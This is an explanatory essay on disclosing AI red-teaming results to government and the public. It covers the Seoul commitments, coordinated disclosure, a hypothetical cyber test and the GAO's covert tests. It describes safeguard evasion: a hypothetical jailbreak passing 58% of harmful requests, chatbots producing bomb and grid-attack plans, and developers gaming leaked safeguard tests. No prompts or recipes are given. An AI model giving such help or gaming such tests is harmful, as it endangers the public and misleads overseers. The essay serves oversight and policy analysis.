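# Reporting AI red-teaming results to government: what is disclosed, what is withheld and why

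## What a red-team result contains and who can receive it

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail, misbehave or show a dangerous capability. Developers, the companies that train AI models, red-team their own products, and government institutes in Britain and the United States do it too. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because they are the most likely to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A red-team result is anything such a test produces, from a one-line verdict to the full record of what the testers typed and what the model wrote back. Officials want these results so they can judge a model. But a criminal could use some of the same material to repeat the attack, and a competitor could learn from it, so developers and governments share some parts and withhold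 others.

The US government adopted an official definition of AI red-teaming in October 2023, when President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that every model answers, whereas a red team can change its attack to suit the system it is testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out this advantage.

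### Capability tests and safeguard tests

In a capability test, the red team finds out what the model can do with its safeguards off. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. In a safeguard test, the red team leaves the safeguards on and tries to defeat them.

The British government's testing body, UK AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, the AI Security Institute since), counts tests of both capabilities and safeguards as red-teaming. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described early work of each kind. To test capabilities, the security firm Trail of Bits split a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models against experts on each. It concluded that the models available then might help a novice with a limited number of those tasks. To test safeguards, the institute worked with the company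 Faculty AI and found that basic prompting broke the models' defences immediately, while more sophisticated jailbreaks (inputs written to get round a model's refusals) took a couple of hours.

A tester learns nothing from a refusal about what the model could have done. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI is NIST's AI testing unit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, criticises publishing only results with the safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. The definition in Biden's order likewise covered models with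 dangerous capabilities even if users only ever got them with safeguards attached.

Safeguard tests need their own standard. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state a requirement, such as that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, and to name the attackers they have in mind before collecting evidence. A company can reasonably release a very capable model behind strong safeguards, so a reader told only that a model "passed" does not know whether it is harmless or just well guarded.

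### Five levels of detail

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests how well a new model can attack computer networks and how well its safeguards block harmful requests. To measure capability, the developer turns the safeguards off and gives the model ten attempts at each of 40 break-in tasks, 20 at apprentice level and 20 at expert level. Under the developer's own rules, the model crosses a danger threshold if it succeeds in half of the expert attempts. To test the safeguards, the red team sends 500 harmful requests to the finished product, and the developer requires that no more than 5% get through.

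| Level of detail | What the invented test yields |
|---|---|
| Verdict against a threshold | Capability threshold not reached; safeguard requirement met |
| Aggregate scores | 172 of 200 apprentice attempts succeed (86%) and 62 of 200 expert attempts (31%); 20 of 500 harmful requests get through (4%) |
| Test conditions | The model version; a budget of two million tokens (word fragments) per attempt; a rerun of five expert tasks on five times that budget, in which successes rise from 14 of 50 (28%) to 27 of 50 (54%); a jailbreak that took 11 hours to find and let 290 of 500 requests through (58%) until the company patched its filter |
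| Prompts and transcripts | The tasks, the logs of every attempt, the 500 requests with the replies, and the exact wording of the jailbreak |
| Working harmful output | Code that exploits a previously unknown flaw in a real, widely used file-server program |

A regulator can tell from the verdict whether the company is following its own rules, but not how close the model came to the company's limit. A rival learns that the company sees no cyber obstacle to a launch. An attacker learns almost nothing, and a citizen gets reassurance that they can't check. That reassurance is weaker than it seems, because a red team that finds no danger may have missed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that testers with little time or access often miss flaws. Real published findings can be nearly as short as this verdict. In a list of its work, the AI Security Institute summed up its cyber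 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by calling it one of the strongest models it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks end to end.

From the aggregate scores, the regulator learns that the model scored 31% against a threshold of 50%, and can compare that with last year's model. A rival can compare its own model's score. An attacker learns that the model is good at apprentice work, which helps a little in choosing a tool, and a citizen can follow the trend. Government testers have published aggregate scores. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, gives a success rate above 40% on software tasks that take an hour, up from below 5% in late 2023. A tester can release scores but keep the questions secret, so that later models don't score too well because they saw the questions in training. Scale AI did this in October 2026 with a chemistry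 benchmark it built in partnership with CAISI. It reported accuracy of about 67% for the best of roughly 30 models and withheld the data, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (CAISI was renamed CAISSI that autumn).

The test conditions cast doubt on the invented verdict. With the larger token budget, the model succeeded in 54% of attempts, which is above the threshold. Five tasks are too few to show that the full set would give the same result, but a regulator who knows about the rerun will ask why the company's rule specifies the smaller budget. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques used to draw out the model's best performance, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. They wrote their checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks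 and expect much of it to apply to cyber as well. A rival would learn about testing methods from such a list. An attacker would learn that longer runs succeed more often and that a jailbreak was found within 11 hours. Few citizens will read about token budgets, but independent experts can, and can say publicly whether the evidence supports the verdict.

With the prompts and transcripts, a regulator can regrade the test, checking whether the 62 expert successes were real and how close the failures came. A rival could copy the tasks and train its next model on them. An attacker would get the wording of the jailbreak, which may still work on other companies' models or, with small changes, on this one. A citizen would get hundreds of logs to read. This material need not all be disclosed at once. For example, one item on the STREAM checklist is a single sample question with the model's response.

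The working exploit is most useful to an attacker, who can use it without access to the model. A regulator hardly needs the code to judge the model, but the government office that can warn the maker of the file-server program does need it. Citizens benefit from the repair without seeing the exploit, and a rival learns little from it about how the model works.

### Four parties and two routes

Four parties handle red-team results: the tester, the developer, the government and the public. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a developer tests its own model or a government institute does the testing. The public includes competitors, attackers and ordinary citizens, and anything published for one group is available to the others.

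Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed sharing different information with different recipients. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to government. Red-team results and evidence of dangerous capabilities would go to government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information of their own. A company could also tell some agencies and not others about a dangerous capability. They also said that officials need the means to keep the material secure, the expertise to understand it, the authority to act on it, and independence.

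A result can reach government by two routes. In the first, the developer tests its own model and reports the result. It chooses the tests and, unless a law says otherwise, how many of the five levels to disclose. Several developers already give national AI safety institutes many details of their tests, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Their written commitments can be looser than this practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that "aims" to inform the authorities once a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information "may" include the design of the evaluation, its results and the plans for mitigation. The paper gives the company 50% on this point because the wording is vague. Under such a commitment, the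 developer in the invented example would not have to tell the government anything, because it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

In the other route, the government tests the model and tells the developer what it found. The government then has the transcripts from the start, and the developer may have less information. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. It gives companies feedback without any warranty of accuracy and leaves release decisions to them because, it says, it is not a regulator. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, state testers also have the advantage of being able to use national security information when they design tests. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

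### Telling the government and telling the public

Disclosure to government and disclosure to the public are separate decisions. Officials can read whatever a company publishes, but a report to officials reaches nobody else until somebody decides to release it. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it went on testing models internally, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. This ended public access to new assessments without reducing the information available to the government. CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The government can also withdraw information about the testing agreements themselves. The Commerce Department removed the May announcement of CAISI's deals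 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website within a week, as Reuters found in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

McCaslin and colleagues advise a developer to leave sensitive details out of its public report, give those details to an independent body such as a national institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen what was left out.

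### The two-tier norm

Most later rules build on an arrangement in which the public gets a summary and government gets more detail. It grew out of two sets of voluntary promises. Several American companies made the first set in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They agreed to have both staff and outsiders red-team new models for risks that included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They also agreed to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They would publish reports on major new models, including the safety evaluations, but would publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". These promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4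 and everything else then on the market.

So the public tier and its exception existed in 2023, but the government tier was incomplete. The companies promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information and to engage closely with governments "as appropriate", but they did not promise to give officials the material they kept out of the public reports. Read literally, the exception was also narrower than it looks, because the same sentence calls for the results of adversarial testing for a model's fitness to deploy and does not apply the exception to them.

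The second set of commitments is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Chinese and American ones, had agreed to them. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, paragraph VII of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits the companies to being open with the public about how they assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should still share" what they cannot publish, in more detail, with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

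In the invented test, the jailbreak wording and the exploit clearly fall under the exception for risk, the company's testing techniques arguably fall under the commercial exception, and the verdict falls under neither. The rerun at 54% is harder to classify. Publishing it would show everyone that the company's verdict is fragile, but it would also add some risk by showing attackers that longer runs work better. Whether a small added risk justifies withholding the result depends on how one reads the sentence. Any increase in risk is enough if the test of proportion applies only to commercial secrets, but if it applies to both exceptions, the company has to weigh the risk against what the public would gain. The signatories named nobody to settle the point, so each company decides for itself.

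They also left open who gets the rest and how much of it. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so Britain, which co-hosted the summit, has no special claim on an American developer's results. "Trusted actors" is undefined, and the paragraph sets no minimum level of detail. A company could publish its verdict, give its home government only the aggregate scores, and fairly claim to have kept the promise.

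## Reasons for withholding details, and the objections to them

The Seoul commitments allow a result to be kept from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. Testers and developers also give two other reasons. A published test soon stops working as a test, which is why UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, and companies may tell officials less if they expect officials to pass it on. Each of the four is a good argument for withholding some material, but a company or an agency can also cite it for material it doesn't fit, and readers can notice this only if they know what the argument assumes.

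### Harmful content

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the many types he distinguished, a data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information that is already available makes its use more likely. The hypothetical test of a model's hacking skills produced all three: working code for an unknown flaw (data), the discovery that longer runs succeed more often (idea), and the bare news that the model is good at breaking into networks (attention).

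The argument for withholding harmful detail goes like this:

1. Somebody who reads the detail could do harm that they could not otherwise do, or could do it sooner or more cheaply.
2. Attackers would gain more from the detail than defenders would.
3. Leaving the detail out of publications keeps it from most attackers for long enough to matter.
4. The tester should therefore not publish it.

Most disputes about a particular result concern what attackers already have. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The rest depends on whether a solution exists and how much effort defenders need to find and spread it.

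Even when every piece of information is already in some library or forum, an attacker still has to find the pieces, discard the wrong ones and put the rest in order. A detail from a red-team test adds to public knowledge if it saves that work. The hypothetical red team needed 11 hours to find its jailbreak. Suppose 100 people want to misuse the model and five have the skill to find the jailbreak alone. Publishing the wording would save those five people 11 hours each and give the other 95 a jailbreak they would never have had. If basic prompting had broken the safeguards at once, as it did in UK AISI's early tests, publication would have given almost nobody anything new.

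Critics of secrecy point out that attackers can use the same model, have plenty of time and share jailbreaks with one another. On this view, withholding details doesn't hinder attackers, but it does hinder outside researchers, other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and citizens who might press the company to fix it.

The objection that attackers will find withheld details on their own is right about anything easy to rediscover. It is much less convincing where the discovery took a skilled team several weeks, because most would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience. A tester can also inform defenders without publishing, by sending the details to the developer, other developers or a government office. Withholding also leaves the tester free to publish later, while publication cannot be undone.

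These reasons don't justify withholding the finding itself. Reading that a red team broke the safeguards in 11 hours, and that 58% of harmful requests then got through, gives someone hardly any help in repeating the attack. The only argument that could justify withholding the finding is that it creates an attention hazard by drawing attention to what the model can do. But almost any bad news about a model does that, so an agency that accepted this reason alone could withhold every unfavorable finding.

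### Telling the maker first

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in software security between publishing a flaw and hiding it. Whoever finds the flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a fixed period and then publishes, usually whether or not the maker has fixed it. The deadline gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason not to delay.

Organisations that disclose software flaws give makers different periods to fix them before publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from the people who find flaws to the software's makers, normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, allows 120 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maker releases a patch within the 90 days,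 Project Zero withholds the technical details for another 30 so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Project Zero gives the maker seven days.

The exploit in the hypothetical test fits this system well. The AI developer would tell the maker of the file-server program on day 0. Under Project Zero's rules, the details would come out on day 50 if the maker released a patch on day 20, or on day 90 if the maker did nothing.

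A rule that lets the finder publish after the repair gives no clear date for a jailbreak, because it is hard to say when a jailbreak has been repaired. A software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, and correcting that code closes it. A jailbreak takes advantage of what a model learned in training, which is spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The developer can train the model to refuse a particular wording, or add a filter, and the share of harmful requests that get through might fall from 58% to 3%, but it rises again when somebody rewords the attack.

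A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so there may be no single developer to tell. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on freely downloadable models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots, whose inner workings they could not see. If a tester publishes a jailbreak after one company blocks it, another company's users may still be exposed. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, and a coordinator such as CERT can tell all the makers together. With a jailbreak, though, the coordinator has to try the attack on each model to learn which companies to tell. People may already have downloaded some of the affected models, and the developers can't repair those copies.

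Red-teaming may reveal a dangerous capability that the developer has no good way to patch. If a model can help a novice plan an attack on a power station, the developer can add safeguards, but lasting protection may depend on better barriers at the power station, which cost money and take years. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying computer security's disclosure practices to AI for this sort of reason. Those practices developed in a field where defenders could often find a fix and distribute it quickly.

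A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a new filter for every user in an afternoon, while many users of ordinary software leave patches uninstalled for months. A short deadline before publication is therefore reasonable for jailbreaks. The published report could give the finding, the model version and the company's response, but leave out the jailbreak's wording for as long as it still works on any company's model.

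### Trade secrets and company security

Good testing is expensive, and the records show how a company got the best performance out of the model, how it built its filters, and sometimes what its next product can do. A rival that reads those records gets the benefit without paying for the testing. If this happens routinely, companies have less reason to spend money on testing, and the public ends up less safe. The argument depends on this harm to the public, because otherwise it shows only that publication would cost the company money.

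Company security is a separate concern that is often listed under the same heading. Test records can describe which requests are flagged, how many flagged requests lead to a ban, and which internal systems hold the model. An attacker who knows that a company bans accounts after five flagged requests can stop at four. The list of internal systems would help a thief who wants to copy the model.

The company itself decides what to label a trade secret, and it is at least as tempted to hide an embarrassing result as a valuable one. A rival can't build anything from knowing that a model succeeded in 31% of expert break-in tasks. If that figure hurts the company, it does so by damaging its reputation with customers and officials, whereas a trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. Some copying also benefits the public. If a rival copies a filter that catches more requests for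 help with weapons, the rival's product becomes safer too.

Companies can answer that even a bare score is sensitive before a launch, because rivals can learn from it what is coming. They can also argue that nobody will pay to invent a better filter if everyone else gets it for free. Both points are fair, but neither justifies keeping details secret forever or from everybody. A score loses most of its sensitivity on launch day. Officials don't compete with the company, so they can study its methods without taking its customers, provided they can store the material safely. That is difficult, because an office holding several developers' test records would attract spies. A company might therefore reasonably ask officials to read its most sensitive records on its premises.

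### Protecting the test

Developers may train a later model on published questions, by accident or on purpose, and its score then partly measures memory.

The hypothetical test shows how large the error can be. The model succeeded in 31% of its 200 expert attempts, ten at each of 20 tasks. Suppose eight of those tasks leak and the next model learns them perfectly but is otherwise no better. It would succeed in all 80 attempts at the leaked tasks and, if the other 12 tasks are of average difficulty, in about 37 of the 120 attempts at those. Its total would be about 117 successes out of 200, or 58.5%, which is above the company's danger threshold of 50% even though its skill at new attacks has not changed.

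A leak in a capability test thus makes a model look more dangerous, which no developer wants, whereas a leak in a safeguard test makes it look safer. If the 500 harmful requests become public, a company can train its model to refuse exactly those 500 and report that none get through, while new requests succeed as often as before. Developers are therefore more tempted to cheat on safeguard tests, which strengthens the case for keeping the contents of those tests secret.

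The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the test. The answer key may be wrong on some questions, the grader may have counted failures as successes, or the testers may have given the model too little time. A developer that receives a bad mark on a secret test can't find out what it did wrong.

Testers can reduce that drawback while keeping the current test secret. They can publish a few sample questions, release old questions when they replace them, and let an independent reviewer inspect the full set in confidence. Writing replacements takes expert labour, so a government that wants secret tests has to keep paying for new questions. Testers also sometimes apply the argument for secrecy too broadly. It covers questions, prompts and grading keys that are still in use, but disclosing the score, the number of runs or the token budget can't spoil the test.

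### Candour

Officials depend on developers for much of what they know about unreleased models. If candid reports lead to bad headlines, lawsuits or fines, developers learn to write less candid ones. On this argument, officials should promise confidentiality, because a full report that only they can read does more for safety than a thin public one. Breaking that promise might do the most harm before any report is written, because a company that expects punishment for what it finds in testing has a reason not to look.

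Aviation has acted on this idea since the 1970s. NASA collects confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removes the names, and puts the accounts in a public database. The US aviation regulator may not use them to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Anonymity is harder to achieve for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them and readers can often guess which one a report describes.

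The main objection is that candour matters less once governments stop relying on companies' goodwill. A legislature can require reports and penalise false ones, and state testers can examine a model themselves. Confidentiality also removes the public pressure that might have made the company fix the weakness.

A law can require a company to hand over the results it has, but it is much harder to prove that the company should have spent another month looking, or that an employee chose not to write down a worrying hunch. The candour argument therefore still applies in a mandatory system, though in a reduced form. It supports protecting a company from punishment for problems that it looks for and reports voluntarily, but it doesn't justify withholding a result that a government tester obtained without the company's help.

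### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, obtained results in that way. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to look into the malicious use of AI. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes how investigators got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

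GAO chose Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. It based the choice on survey and web traffic data, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. With experts' advice, GAO settled on two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, labelled them A to D and tested each one once.

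All four platforms had some safeguards, which included refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed them using what GAO calls common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. The plans from Platforms A and B each described a vehicle bomb at a specific building in a major city, with an exact date and time. Platform C's plan was a drone attack on specific substations. Platform D's plan was an attack on substations with firearms, and it included a suggested season.

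The investigators asked experts which parts of the plans they could safely check, then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to find out whether the plans would work. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that his team showed a bomb recipe to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the bomb would detonate. FedScoop reported that the experts also told GAO the grid attack would have an effect.

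GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one attack date matched no scheduled event, some maps were inaccurate, and some responses overlooked physical barriers. GAO altered some of its checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bomb scenario produced no hallucinations (confident false statements). But only those two gave exact dates, so the wrong date presumably came from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the bomb designs.

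GAO warns that the 12-hour time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators were professionals. MeriTalk reports that they also drew on outside sources and their own knowledge to put the plans together, so the platforms were not the only source. On its summary page, GAO says that the information was not new and that the platforms assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months".

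Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline. Nobody had tried to write the same plans without a chatbot, so there was no way to tell how much the chatbot helped. According to IBTimes UK, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. That reply is hard to reconcile with the summary page, which makes a claim about speed when it says "hours rather than weeks or months". Without a comparison, that claim is the opinion of experienced investigators, who may well be right.

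GAO accepted other criticisms from Anthropic, agreeing that the tests captured a single moment, included too few trials for statistical significance, and could not support a comparison between platforms. Anthropic also said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and it asked GAO to make clear which details in the plans had come from ChatGPT. It reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report contains no independent check of these results. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged three of the original responses to have fallen short of its policies, and that the newer model refused the prompts behind them. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was below 1%. That rate would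 look excellent in a published report, even though GAO got information that it considered usable for an attack.

Google said it took the work very seriously, that its rules forbid using Gemini for dangerous activities, and that its models had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI said its moderation varies by type of account, and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. It also reported improvements since the spring.

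### What GAO withheld

Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all. The report would draw attention to a use of chatbots that some readers had not considered. GAO decided that staying silent would be worse, and published the finding but left out much of the detail.

GAO left out the recipes, and the argument from harmful content clearly applies to them. The information was already public, but that doesn't weaken the argument much. According to GAO, the platforms found and arranged scattered material, and publishing a recipe would give every reader the result. GAO's checks would make publication even more dangerous, because someone who gets bomb instructions from a chatbot can't be sure they work, while readers of GAO's version would know that a bomb squad commander had endorsed it.

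The same argument applies to the targets. The report mentions a specific hotel, a convention centre and several substations, but the summary table doesn't name them. GAO also redacted parts of an attack timeline, modified a picture that Platform C had created, and left out where the vehicle at the convention centre was supposed to go. Homeland Security News Wire says GAO omitted that last detail to keep the report from serving as a blueprint. The owners of those sites could use such details to improve their security, but an ordinary reader loses almost nothing without them.

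GAO withheld its prompts because they could help others reproduce the experiments, according to IBTimes UK. This harmful-content argument is weaker here because GAO calls the techniques common and all four companies say they have strengthened their products. Still, the exact wording would save a novice time and might work on models that GAO didn't test. Protecting the test is an equally good reason to withhold the prompts, although GAO does not seem to have given it. If GAO published them and repeated the tests next year, the companies could have trained their models to refuse those specific prompts, so a better result would prove little.

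Both reasons are weaker grounds for withholding details from the companies. In its October letter, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Claude had written its part of the material, so Anthropic would learn nothing dangerous that its own product couldn't supply. A company might block only the prompts it received and announce that it had fixed the problem, but GAO could hold a few back for a second test. OpenAI evidently had the requests from its own test, since it ran them again.

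In older covert tests, GAO expected to share more. *Investigative Operations*, GAO's 2007 testimony to Congress, describes a "corrective action briefing" after each operation, where investigators shared the results with the tested organisation and suggested remedies if necessary. In 2026 the companies heard about the findings before the public did. Their comments appear in a report dated 16 October, so they had at least 33 days' notice before the release, somewhat less than CERT's 45 days, though they may have known earlier. The notice is of limited use to a company that can't reproduce the problem.

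Without the conversations, readers also can't answer OpenAI's question about how much of each plan came from the chatbot and how much from the investigators. GAO referred OpenAI to the description of GAO's methods. It could instead let an independent expert read the full record and state publicly which parts the chatbots had supplied, which would keep the dangerous material private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar approach for developers' own tests.

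The last omission is the hardest to defend. GAO named the four platforms but did not say which one produced which plan. IBTimes UK reports that GAO withheld this for the same reason as the prompts, because disclosure could help others repeat the experiments. An attacker would learn which chatbot had helped with a bomb, but the investigators got plans from all four, and anyone can try them all. Disclosure would not reveal a trade secret, because GAO used only products open to any customer, and it would not spoil a future test. Keeping the companies candid is also a weak reason, since GAO ran the tests without their help, even if it wanted their officials to talk to it afterwards.

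A better reason for withholding the names is that readers would treat the results as a ranking. GAO ran one test on each platform and used two different scenarios, so the results can't show which chatbot is safest. The worry is sensible, but it has nothing to do with danger, secrets, future tests or cooperation, and GAO could have printed the names with a warning.

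## Mandatory reports to the US Department of Commerce, 2023–2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require companies building the most powerful AI models to report the results of their own tests. Before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, Commerce sent out one survey and proposed a regulation that would have required companies to report every quarter.

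### What the order required

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models", as the Federal Register put it. A dual-use foundation model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be useful in many contexts. It also had to be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do them well. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

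A company can't know whether a model fits that description before training it, so the order added a test based on computing power. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

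Developers had to report three kinds of information. The first was their current and planned training, including how they protected it from attack. The second was who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and how the developer protected them. The third was the model's red-team results and what the developer had done to improve them.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

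1. whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
2. finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them;
3. using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
4. the possibility that the model copies or spreads itself.

The third subject is vague enough to cover both a propaganda campaign and a model that operates factory equipment. Chemical and nuclear weapons appear in the definition of a dual-use model but not among the four subjects, so a company that had tested its model on nerve agents was not clearly required to report the result during the interim period.

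The bigger gap is that the words "has conducted" covered only tests a company had run, and section 4.2 did not require it to run any. A company that never tested whether its model could help with a biological weapon had nothing to report on that subject.

If the model in the hypothetical hacking test had been large enough to fall under the order, the developer would have had to give Commerce its cyber results even though the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. That is an improvement on a voluntary promise to tell the authorities only when a model reaches a critical level. But the order didn't specify how detailed the results had to be. The company could have argued that its verdict and scores were the results, while Commerce could have cited the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" to demand the transcripts.

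### The threshold in numbers

A common estimate of the computing power that training takes is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 35 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so its developer would have to report. If the developer stopped at 30 trillion tokens, the total would fall below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25, although the model's abilities would be nearly the same. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models that anyone could download in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under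 half the threshold.

The result depends on how a company counts operations. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step. If a company counted that step as one operation, the 500-billion-parameter model would total about 5.3 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the reporting duty. Commerce later closed this loophole in its proposed rule by specifying that the combined step counts as two operations.

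The threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of DNA, would just exceed it at 1.2 × 10^23 operations. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs achieve well below the maximum, and at 40% of it the job would take 29 days, so the order covered any site that could train a reportable model in about a month.

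Computing power is a convenient measure because a company knows the figure before training starts and can't easily dispute it. But it is a poor measure of danger, because as training methods improve, developers can get the same hacking ability from a smaller run that falls below a fixed threshold. The executive order of June 2026 instead uses a classified measure of cyber capability.

### The Defense Production Act

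A president normally needs authority from Congress to make private companies report to the government, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. So Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents take steps to make sure American industry can supply the country's defence.

The power to require these reports comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when he needs them to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes collecting information for studies of the industrial base's ability to support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce agency that also runs export controls, already used section 705 to survey defence suppliers. Alan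 Estevez, who headed BIS, said in its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the new reports would build on the agency's long history of such surveys.

BIS set out its reasoning in the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024):

1. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software already use AI, and dual-use foundation models could make their products better.
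2. The government therefore needs to know which companies are building these models and whether to encourage more of them.
3. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable and secure enough for defence work, where an accident can kill people.
4. Foreign adversaries and others may use the models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know about dangerous capabilities in order to prepare.

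Red-team results enter at the third and fourth steps. Critics, among them Republican politicians and free-market groups, called this use of the Act a stretch. They argued that the Act exists to get things produced, and that testing whether a consumer chatbot can help a terrorist has little to do with what industry can supply to the army. BIS's description of its surveys gives them some support, since most questions concern employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and only some surveys add a few non-standard questions. Critics also feared that a president could use the same argument to regulate a whole technology without asking Congress.

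Defenders could reply that section 705 is worded very broadly and that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. They could add that the order only required information and didn't stop anyone from selling a model.

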